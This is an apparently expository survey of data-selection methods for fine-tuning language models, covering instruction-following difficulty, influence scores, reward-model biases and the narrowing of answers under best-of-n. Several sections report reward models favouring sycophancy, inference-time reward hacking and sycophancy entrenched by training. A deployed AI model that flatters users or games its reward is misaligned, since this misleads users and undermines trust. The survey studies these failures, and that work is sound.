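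Relevance can also mean two things, that a response addresses its prompt or that it suits the developer's target task. A reward model can assess only the first, because its input doesn't include the target task. An excellent answer about knitting gets the same high score whether the developer is building a craft assistant or a medical one. The recommender study by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each line of reasoning on the target task.

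### Instruction-following difficulty

The most widely used measures of training informativeness start from the probabilities a language model gives to a response. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and roughly corresponds to the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) compares the perplexity of a response y with and without its prompt x:

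$$\text{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{\text{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

If the prompt raises the average log-probability per token from −2.0 to −1.5, the IFD is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If it raises the average only to −1.9, the IFD is 0.90. The second pair counts as harder and more informative because the model makes less use of the prompt and so has more to learn about following it. Developers discard pairs with an IFD of 1 or more, where the prompt doesn't help the model predict the response.

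An irrelevant response also gets an IFD near 1, because the prompt barely helps predict it. IFD therefore can't reliably distinguish a response that is hard to predict from one that barely addresses its prompt. A reward model can help by removing the irrelevant responses first.

Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, point out a different flaw, which is that IFD averages over every token. They define the effect of the prompt on a single token as

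$$\Delta_t=\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

so that IFD equals the exponential of minus the average Δ. In a response about a famous scientist, "Einstein" is easy to predict after "Albert" whatever the instruction was, so its Δ is close to zero. If every token had a Δ of 0.01, the IFD would be 0.99 and the pair would rank near the top, even though no token depended much on the instruction. In one dataset of 52,000 pairs, 22% of response tokens had a Δ within 0.01 of zero when the researchers used GPT-2 to compute it, and about 28% did with two newer models.

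The selective version, S-IFD, averages only over the tokens whose Δ is among the largest k% in absolute value across the whole dataset. For example, a response with eight tokens at a Δ of 0 and two at a Δ of 1 has an IFD of 0.82, which makes it look fairly difficult. Averaging over only the two affected tokens gives 0.37, so the high score came from the eight tokens that the instruction did not affect.

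Rewording that preserves the meaning can also change both scores sharply. In one example, replacing "average" with "mean" in an arithmetic question made both drop. Fu and colleagues therefore add small random noise to the token embeddings several times and recompute S-IFD each time. They shortlist the pairs with the highest average, then keep those with the lowest variance. Models trained on the 5% of data selected this way beat models trained on all of it by up to 5.48 points, averaged over eight benchmarks. However, IFD and S-IFD normally rank prompt-response pairs across a dataset, so these results don't show how well they would work for choosing among several responses to one prompt.

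### How much one example helps with others

A difficult example may be difficult for reasons that don't carry over to anything else. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, instead measure how far one example helps a model with related ones. They place a candidate example a_i in the model's input as a demonstration, without any training, and measure how much the IFD of another example b falls:

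$$\text{ICI}_{i\to b}=\text{IFD}(y_b\mid x_b)-\text{IFD}(y_b\mid a_i,x_b)$$

They call this in-context influence. To choose the test examples, or probes, they find the candidate's nearest neighbours by meaning, sort them into clusters, and take the most complex instruction from each cluster. A reward model does appear at this step, but it rates the complexity of instructions, not the quality of responses. The final score is a weighted average over the set of probes B_i:

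$$\text{wICI}(a_i)=\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{b\in B_i}\frac{1-\cos(x_i,x_b)}{2}\,\text{ICI}_{i\to b}$$

where cos is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two prompts. Suppose a demonstration lowers a probe's IFD from 0.80 to 0.65. If the two prompts have a similarity of 0.9, the improvement of 0.15 gets a weight of 0.05. At a similarity of 0.6, it gets a weight of 0.2. The score therefore rewards examples that help with prompts unlike their own.

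High difficulty turned out to be a poor guide to influence. The top 10% of examples by IFD and the top 10% by influence overlapped by 10.1% on one dataset and 14.4% on another, and two unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%. Over the full lists, the rank correlations were 0.39 and 0.26. (The paper's abstract calls the correlation negative, but these figures are positive.)

Han and Huang fine-tuned two models on 10% of each dataset and had an AI judge compare them with models trained on the full dataset. Their winning score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses. On one dataset, the influence method scored 1.215 and 1.261 for the two models, slightly above plain IFD at 1.198 and 1.248. DEITA, which uses learned raters of instruction complexity and response quality, scored 1.076 and 1.099. It ranked last among the five selection methods in all four combinations of model and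 dataset, though it still beat training on the full dataset. Its results on standard benchmarks were more competitive. This is moderate evidence that a quality rating doesn't capture everything that makes an example useful for training.

The same paper includes a test of relevance to a target task. The researchers used their method to select 30% of a set of medical questions and answers, then compared it with a random 30% and with the full set. On the MedQA exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.0 with the selected data, 29.5 with the random data and 44.2 with the full set. On a broader medical test, the scores were 65.3, 45.7 and 71.3, so the full set did better than the selected data there. The data was relevant because the researchers started from a medical dataset, not because the influence score identified it as medical.

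### The spread of a model's own answers

IFD relies on a single reference response, so it can be high just because the reference uses a different format or tone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, ignore the reference when scoring a prompt. They sample five answers to it from the model at a high temperature of 1.4 and turn each into a vector v_k of length one, using the model's internal states. The first part of their score measures how far the answers spread around their mean μ:

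$$D(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert v_k-\mu\rVert^2=1-\lVert\mu\rVert^2$$

The second part measures whether the answers vary in more than one direction. If γ_1 ≥ γ_2 ≥ … are the amounts of variation along successive directions, then

$$I(x)=1-\frac{\gamma_1}{\sum_j\gamma_j}$$

The score is (1 − λ)D + λI, and λ = 0.4 works best. Five identical answers score zero on both parts. If three answers share one approach and the other two share an unrelated one, D is 0.48, but I is zero because all the variation lies along the line between the two groups. The total is 0.29. Five answers with nothing in common give a D of 0.8, an I of 0.75 and a total of 0.78. A prompt that produces two distinct solutions therefore scores much lower than one where the model gives a different answer every time, whether the variety comes from versatility or confusion.

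The method sorts prompts into 1,000 groups by meaning and takes the highest-scoring prompts from each, which protects diversity across prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on 10,000 examples chosen this way from a pool of 52,000 averaged 50.85 on reasoning, knowledge and coding tests, compared with 46.06 for a random selection and 37.93 for the 10,000 lowest-ranked examples. The gain depended on the settings. Using either part of the score alone, or raising the temperature to 2.0, brought the average below 44, which is worse than random selection.

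Li and colleagues also scored prompts with a Qwen model and trained the Llama model on the resulting data. The Llama model still averaged 50.19. Since the Qwen model's answers worked almost as well as the Llama model's own, the score may depend more on the prompt than on what the Llama model lacks.

Answer divergence measures within-prompt diversity, but the method uses it only to choose prompts. The training response is the one already in the dataset. Fine-tuning on it raises the probability of one response to the prompts where the model's answers varied most. The paper reports accuracy after training but not diversity, so it is unclear how much of that variety remains.

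### Choosing prompts by the student's poor answers

In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that a low reward can identify useful training material better than a high one. But the answer that received the low reward was not itself included in the training set.

Their experiment involves a student, the small model being trained, and a teacher, a stronger model that writes the training data. Each round has four steps:

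1. The student answers every question in an existing "seed" dataset.
2. A selection rule scores those answers and picks 1,000 of the questions.
3. The teacher writes a new question modelled on each selected one, then writes an answer to it.
4. The researchers add the new pairs to those from earlier rounds and fine-tune a fresh copy of the student on all of them.

A low reward here means the student answered the seed question badly. The student then trains on the teacher's answer to a related question, so this experiment provides no evidence that training the student on its own low-reward answers would work.

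The two main rules were to select for low reward, as scored by an openly available reward model, or for high loss. The loss is also computed on the student's own answer, which the student generates by always taking the most likely token. A high loss therefore means that even the student's preferred answer had a low probability. This measures uncertainty without an answer key or a second model. The researchers ran the comparison on grade-school mathematics (GSM8k), competition mathematics, logic puzzles, and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. They used a different 7- or 8-billion-parameter student for each task.

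Choosing questions at random required 1.3 to 2 times as much data to match the best rule on each task. Choosing questions with high loss worked best overall. Choosing those with low reward worked slightly better on the logic puzzles but worse than random choice on the Game of 24, which Kessler and colleagues attribute to the reward model's preference for longer answers. Another possible factor is that ranking questions by reward compares scores across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't calibrate.

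In the direct comparison, which covers only GSM8k and one student model, the student did better when trained on questions with high loss or low reward than on questions with low loss or high reward. The selection also had to be strict, since sampling questions in proportion to their exponentiated scores produced almost the same mix as random sampling and little benefit.

The method works because the teacher's new questions resemble the selected seed questions as a group. The median loss and reward of the selected seeds correlated strongly with those of the new data, although the match between an individual seed and the data generated from it was weak. Two rules designed to keep the seeds varied did little better than random selection. The researchers suggest that the teacher's rewriting already adds noise, and that selecting for diversity may add more.

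The kind of difficulty also matters. Selecting questions that the student got wrong worked well on three tasks but did worse than random selection on GSM8k. The result is therefore best taken as evidence for choosing prompts where the student is weak, and it does not show which response to pair with each prompt.

### Fit between response and learner

The best available response usually comes from the strongest model, but it isn't always the best one to train on. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 prompts and fine-tuned five small base models on each set of answers. Answers from larger models often gave worse results than answers from smaller models in the same family. Answers from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave better results than those from the 27-billion one for almost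 every base model, and answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave better results than those from the 405-billion one.

Average reward mostly rose with generator size within a family, so it couldn't explain these reversals. Xu and colleagues proposed dividing it by a penalty for responses that the student finds unlikely:

$$\text{CAR}=\frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

Here r is the average reward of a generator's responses, L is their average loss under the untrained student, and β is 3. The Compatibility-Adjusted Reward correlated 0.89 with the students' eventual results, compared with 0.87 for the reward alone. The choice of reward model made a much bigger difference, as correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 across the three tested.

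The formula depends on where the reward scale starts, as do weights proportional to reward. Suppose generator A has a reward of 1 and a loss of 0.5, while B has a reward of 2 and a loss of 1. Their adjusted rewards are 0.40 and 0.50, so B ranks higher. Adding ten to every reward changes the adjusted rewards to 4.4 and 3.0, so A ranks higher.

Later studies have confirmed the basic finding for newer models. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the strongest teacher scored 27.0 on the target benchmark but produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7. A mid-ranked teacher produced the best student, which scored 22.8. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) reports that higher teacher accuracy doesn't consistently lead to higher student accuracy.

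GRAPE applies the idea of fit to individual responses. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collect several responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest probability under the base model, before any fine-tuning. Later papers, including *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), compute this as the average log-probability per token:

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y}\ \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log \pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

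where π_0 is the base model. Without the average, the rule would favour short responses, because every extra token lowers the total.

On reasoning problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 41.5 when trained on GRAPE's choices, compared with 38.8 when trained on responses from the 405-billion-parameter Llama and 31.7 when trained on three times as many randomly chosen responses. In a more general test with 350,000 prompts, training on GRAPE's choices beat training on a random response to each prompt by 2.4 to 3.9 points across three models. Both tests used only candidates that had already passed a quality check. The reasoning solutions had to be correct, and the general responses came from existing fine-tuning data or had won a preference comparison. The results therefore show that fit is useful for choosing among good responses, but not that it can replace quality.

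Zhang and colleagues separate the choice of prompts from the choice of responses, which partly reconciles selecting high-loss examples with selecting the most probable response. A developer can look for hard prompts and still prefer, for each one, a response in a form that is probable under the model. But a closer fit to the model does not always help. When the researchers trained base models on solutions from a fine-tuned version of the same model, the averages were lower than with the original data, falling from 32.7 to 28.4 for Mistral and from 36.8 to 29.4 for Llama. They attribute this to reduced variety in the solutions, but lower solution quality could have contributed.

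Other work suggests that raw probability is too crude a measure of fit. In *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025), the rule did worse than random selection for a 32-billion-parameter student, while judging each reasoning step from only a few preceding ones did best. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, argue that probable responses are easy to learn from but have little new to teach. A good response should contain tokens that are improbable in absolute terms yet still rank near the top of the student's alternatives. Their rank-surprisal ratio expresses this as

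$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_t \min(\text{rank}_t,\,100)}{\sum_t -\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where the most probable token has rank 1 and a lower ratio is better. Three invented tokens show how it behaves:

| Token | Probability | Rank | Surprisal (−log p) | Rank ÷ surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already expected | 0.90 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| Unusual but plausible | 0.10 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.87 |
| Foreign to the student | 0.0001 | 100 | 9.21 | 10.9 |

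Yang and colleagues had 11 teachers solve 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each teacher's solutions. The ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal (the quantity GRAPE minimises), 0.52 for a language model's quality rating, and 0.23 for the teacher's own performance. These results are all from mathematics, so the ratio may be less useful for open-ended writing, where many continuations are plausible.

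### What a high reward indicates

Xu and colleagues also tested reward selection directly. They sampled five responses to each prompt from one generator, scored them with a reward model, and fine-tuned two student models on the best, the worst or an ordinary sample. The figures are averages over two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares the student's answers with a reference model's.

| Training responses | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
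|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| Ordinary sample | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| Worst of five | 12.0 | 15.1 |

Training on the lowest-scored responses lowered the students' performance by 1.6 to 1.7 points, while training on the highest-scored ones raised it by only 0.2 to 0.7. A low score was therefore a stronger reason to reject a response than a high score was to select it, at least with this reward model, which was the weakest of the three at predicting which generators would produce good training data.

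Quality scores can help more when the candidates differ more. Yang and colleagues also used each rule to choose one solution per problem from 33 candidates, three from each teacher. Choosing by a language model's quality rating beat random choice by 3 to 6 points for all five students. Choosing by the rank-surprisal ratio, which takes the student into account, added another 1 to 5 points for every student. The quality rating came from a prompted judge rather than a trained reward model, but neither takes the student into account.

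A high reward is therefore reasonable evidence of content informativeness when the preferences used to train the reward model favoured accurate, complete answers. It is weak evidence of training informativeness, because the score doesn't depend on what the student has already learned. The Rayleigh answer scores 2.0 whether the student gives it every time or has never produced anything like it. This is especially limiting for best-of-n on a model's own samples, since the model can already write every candidate. Training on the winner mainly makes the model give that kind of answer more often.

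Comparing the selected response with the student's usual answer would better show how much the student could learn from it. If the student's usual answer to the sky question scores 1.9, a response scoring 2.0 offers little improvement. If the usual answer scores −0.5, the same response offers a lot. The scores are comparable because they are for the same prompt. Kessler and colleagues tested something close to this by having a judge score the teacher's and student's answers side by side, then selecting the questions the judge classed as hard. This generally beat random selection, but by less than selecting by the student's own loss did, and it required far more resources.

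## What reward models prefer besides quality

Length, formatting and tone can raise a response's reward score, as accuracy and completeness do. Selecting responses by score therefore favors all of these features in the training set, whether or not they help the reader.

A slight bias can have a large effect on the selected data. Suppose the quality of a model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the responses use bullet points, and the reward model adds 0.1 to the score of any response that does. In a pair where only one response has bullet points, that response scores higher about 60% of the time. But bullet points appear in 78% of the responses that best-of-16 selects, and in 90% with best-of-32. SFT then teaches the model to use them about that often. The share rises more slowly with the number of candidates if the best ones are further apart in quality, because a bonus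 of 0.1 then changes which response is selected less often.

The rise in sycophancy in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* is direct evidence of a bias passing through selection into a trained model. The increase averaged only 1.5 percentage points, but sycophancy fell in just 2 of 20 runs, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven about four times in 10,000.

### Five biases tested with rewritten answers

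Biases like these are hard to measure because features of a response often occur together. A longer answer often contains more information, so a correlation between length and score doesn't show that length itself raised the score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by editing one feature at a time. It tests length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, defined as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

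For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. In one example, "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis". The comparison is between the two rewrites rather than between a rewrite and the original, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

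Across the five features, four openly available reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Disagreement exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness, which is worse than choosing at random.

The reward models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The reward models favoured the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on about 40% of pairs, so the two must have favoured it for different questions. General-purpose models prompted to act as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

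The human labels in this comparison are less reliable than these percentages suggest. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so the share of unanimous votes can be calculated from it. For length, all three annotators agreed on only about one in six of the pairs that had a clear majority. The vagueness labels were the most consistent, but the researchers supplied those themselves because the questions needed expertise.

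Part of the problem seems to come from the preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models, when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, where jargon was the main difference, people chose the response with jargon far less often. The annotators had probably favoured something that came with the jargon, such as expertise, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon as well.

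The proposed fix adds training pairs that break the association. The researchers took existing pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward model to still prefer the other response. They used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature.

| Feature | Pairs on which all three annotators agreed | Change in how often the reward model favoured the feature | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
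|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 57% | −29.8 points | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 32% | −25.8 points | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 16% | −15.2 points | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | 22% | −7.9 points | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | 42% | −10.0 points | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The fix clearly worked for vagueness and jargon, but the intervals for the other three features include zero. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not use the corrected reward models to select training data, so it isn't known how much of the improvement would carry over to a fine-tuned model.

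A reward model can learn to favour a behaviour even when the annotator was told to avoid it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared responses under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those comparisons still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because this reward model scores responses on a list of named behaviours, the researchers could forbid positive weights on undesirable ones, which isn't possible with an ordinary reward model. Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be rewarded more when a developer penalises length.

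### The preference for typical text

Length and jargon are visible on the page. A less obvious bias concerns how ordinary a response is, and it bears more directly on diversity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, and that reward models learn this from them. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

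Here r_true is the response's actual usefulness, and π_ref is a base model. The log-probability that π_ref assigns to a response serves as a measure of typicality, since pretraining fits the model to ordinary text. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt. Here α is a weight, not the temperature it denoted earlier, and it measures the bias. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

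To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict which response people rated more helpful from the difference in average log-probability per token under a base model. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, which is a win rate of about 59%.

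In four other preference datasets, the base model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. The responses in these pairs were not matched on correctness, and GPT-4 annotated one of the datasets.

The link to diversity takes three steps. In RL with a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible model is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

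Substituting the reward from above turns the typicality term into an extra power of π_ref, and the noise cancels because it is the same for every response to the prompt:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, the exponential is constant, so each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref raised to the power γ. Suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With γ = 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%, only because the first joke was more common to begin with.

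The derivation is sound, but the estimate doesn't establish how strong the sharpening is, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole response. For a 200-token response, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.57/200 on the total, so with β = 0.1, γ is about 1.03 instead of 6.7. The bonus can still matter, because a response one standard deviation more typical gains about 0.35 in reward, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by more than 30.

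α may also measure more than bias. Equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear response may well be more probable under a base model. Some of the 0.57 could therefore reflect real quality that the correctness rating didn't measure.

Selecting responses by reward has the same problem. If the candidates come from π_ref, weighting them exponentially by reward produces the same distribution as the RL formula, with the temperature in place of β. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring candidate, however small its lead. If people prefer the more typical of two equally correct answers 59% of the time, a reward model that reproduces this exactly scores that answer 0.35 higher, and best-of-two selects it every time. A gap of 0.1, like the one between the Rayleigh answer and the viewer's-side explanation, could come entirely from the first being the textbook answer.

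*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a more accurate reward model would not remove this bias toward conventional responses, because a perfect estimate of people's preferences includes their preference for the conventional. The paper also reports that a fine-tuned model can be more or less varied than its training data, depending on the model and dataset, so SFT is not inherently biased toward too little diversity. This makes the composition of the selected data even more important.

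Reward models can also favour responses from particular models because their style is familiar. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that current reward models are sensitive to the style of the model that wrote a response, and warns that they may reward the phrasing of the model families that dominate public preference data. If a developer pools candidate responses from several models to get more variety, selecting among them with a reward model could remove much of that variety.

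### Errors at the top of the scale

A reward model can be accurate on average and still work poorly for best-of-n, because best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring response. With 16 candidates, that response comes from the top tenth of the generating model's score distribution about 81% of the time.

The highest score among a set of candidate responses tends to be too high. If each score is the response's quality plus some error, the top-scoring response is likely to have both good quality and an error in its favor. When quality and error are independent and equally variable, error accounts, on average, for half of that response's lead over the average candidate. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

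The winner's curse alone makes selection less useful than the scores suggest, but not harmful. Selection does harm only when bad responses outnumber good ones among the very highest scores, which can happen even when good responses score higher on average. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect answers. If the two are equally common, an answer that scores above 4 is about 17 times as likely to be incorrect as correct.

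*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found signs of this pattern in real reward models. The researchers used several top-ranked reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses had higher mean scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more, and in some settings accuracy did not rise steadily with n.

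Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the best-of-n response either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. To produce the worrying case, a rise followed by a fall, they took 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a reward that matched the true one except in the top 5% of scores, where a higher score meant lower quality. Best-of-4 picks a response from that top 5% about 19% of the time, and best-of-50 picks one 92% of the time. With about 50 or more candidates, a softer rule that picks a response at random using exponential weights achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

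In that experiment, a small error was enough to make true reward fall, but the researchers had added the error deliberately. They also trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on preferences generated by a larger reward model whose scores they treated as the true reward. In some of these runs, true reward again rose and then fell as n increased. Reward models in current use are far larger, so true reward may not start to fall until n is much higher. Both experiments used best-of-n at answer time, but a developer who built a training set with the same rule would select the same responses.

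Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, reach a similar conclusion for RL. If true quality and score are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected quality of the trained model's responses is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)}$$

where q(u) is the true quality of a response with score u. The factor e^(u/β) gives high scores most of the influence. With β = 0.2, a response that scores 1.0 counts 12 times as much as one that scores 0.5. In their calculations, a reward model that was wrong only about the best responses did acceptably under light optimisation, but its win rate collapsed under stronger optimisation. One that ranked the top 10% correctly and misjudged the rest came close to the best achievable result at moderate strength. This is less lenient than it may sound, since the reward model still has to keep every mediocre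 response out of the top 10%.

The next experiment tested whether distinguishing more accurately among the best responses improves the trained model. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing two responses and adding criteria that told them apart. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL on the original general-purpose rubrics won 31.3% of comparisons against a stronger version of itself. Its win rate rose to 33.5% with rubrics refined on a pair of good responses, 36.8% with a pair of excellent ones, and 39.7% with four pairs of excellent responses from a varied set of models. On health questions, the win rate rose from 21.7% with the original rubrics to 34.4% with those refined on the varied set. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons, so the gains may partly reflect its own preferences, but performance on a separate health benchmark also improved.

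On a programming benchmark, *Whether or Where?* (2026) found that the highest-scoring wrong answers were polished, so a simple format check would not catch them. The safe number of candidates also depends on which model wrote them. With one reward model, performance at 32 candidates was 0.011 below its peak for responses from one generator and 0.178 below it for responses from another. A developer therefore can't assume that a number of candidates tuned on one model's responses will suit another's.

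### When the prompt asks for a particular style

A reward model's preference for one style would do less damage if the preference disappeared whenever the prompt required a different style. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether this happens in 24 reward models. Its benchmark has 1,097 items, each with four responses to the same task that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes it the most suitable of the four. One item, about armed robbery, pairs a terse, formal response with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty response with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

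The best reward model scored the right response above a wrong one 69.97% of the time, where chance is 50%. In best-of-four selection, the highest success rate was 49.27%, where chance is 25%, even though the prompt indicated the style. On mathematics and coding, the strongest conventional reward model succeeded about 42% of the time, although the researchers had checked that the solutions were correct.

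Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning often changed how models ranked the responses. The strongest conventional reward model ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings 57.95% of the time. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompted to rank the responses, picked the right one most often but kept the same ranking only 16.34% of the time.

Language models wrote all the responses and tailored prompts, so results could differ with real users. Zhou and Li also did not train a model on the selected responses. Still, if a reward model often fails to favor the style a user requests, there is little reason to expect it to preserve a range of styles when the user requests none.

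In *ExpertGenQA*, Shahgir, Lim and colleagues (2025) raised reward model scores by changing only the style of questions. They generated questions from US railroad safety documents, then told GPT-4o to keep the meaning but rephrase them in the style of questions written by experts. The scores from two reward models rose sharply, and one of them scored the rephrased questions above the experts' own.

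The reward scores also did not track how useful the questions were as training data. When the researchers fine-tuned a document-search model on each of three sets of generated questions, it ranked the right passage first 27.60%, 31.11% or 36.98% of the time, depending on the set. This is indirect evidence about selecting responses, because reward models usually learn to score answers, and here they scored questions. Rephrasing may also have made some questions clearer.

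### Separating bias from real helpfulness

Longer, better-organised responses may score well because they are more helpful. The evidence largely supports this for structure, since people in the *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* study chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did. Correcting for length can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which two such corrections lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

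In the same study, people chose the longer version only a third of the time when it added mostly padding. These findings are compatible if readers like length when it adds content and dislike it when it doesn't. In that case, penalizing all length would remove useful detail, while having no penalty would leave the padding in. Even a feature that most readers like can become too common. If people prefer lists nine times in ten, a training set made up almost entirely of lists is a poor fit for the remaining cases.

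A more complete test would vary length and content separately. For the sky question, a researcher could write four answers: a short one and a long one that explain only Rayleigh scattering, and a short one and a long one that also explain why the sky isn't violet. A reward model that tracks content should score the short answer with both points above the long answer with one. Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs cover only half of this design, because they only add length while holding content fixed.

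More preference labels would not show whether typical responses are better, because the people giving the labels may share the bias toward them. Testing whether readers can then answer questions about the topic or complete a task would provide a different kind of evidence. To study the effect on selection, a developer could train one model on the highest-scoring responses and another on the highest-scoring responses of average length and ordinary formatting, drawn from the same candidate pools. If the second model's answers cover fewer relevant points or contain more errors, the extra length and structure added useful information. If its answers are equally complete and accurate, the reward model was favoring style.

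## Why choosing the highest score narrows the range of answers

Best-of-n can narrow the range of answers even when every candidate is good and the reward model has none of the biases above. Only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt is added to the training set, so if the reward model consistently scores one type of answer higher than another, the same type can be selected for prompt after prompt.

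### The distribution that best-of-n produces

Suppose a prompt has three types of valid answer, and the model writes type A 50% of the time, type B 30% and type C 20%. The reward model ranks C first, A second and B last, and for now every answer of the same type gets the same score. Best-of-four keeps a B answer only when all four candidates are B, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.008. It keeps an A answer when the candidates include at least one A and no C, which has a probability of 0.8⁴ − 0.3⁴, or 0.40. It keeps a C answer in the other 59% of cases, when at least one candidate is C.

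Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the general formula. If no two outcomes have the same score, the probability that best-of-n returns outcome y is

$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^{-}(y)^n$$

where F(y) is the probability that a single draw from the original model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

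| Candidates per prompt | Type A | Type B | Type C | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 40% | 1% | 59% | 2.0 |
| 16 | 3% | under 0.1% | 97% | 1.1 |

The last column, like the Vendi score, is the exponential of a Shannon entropy, here that of the three shares.

Type B is reduced the most at n = 4, because a B answer is chosen only when all four candidates are type B. Across 10,000 prompts like this one, picking a candidate at random would keep about 3,000 B answers, while best-of-four keeps about 80.

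### How far selection moves the data

The usual measure of this shift is the KL divergence of the selected responses from the original model. To calculate it, replace each response's score with its percentile u, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the original model. The highest of n such percentiles has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

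This comes to 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100.

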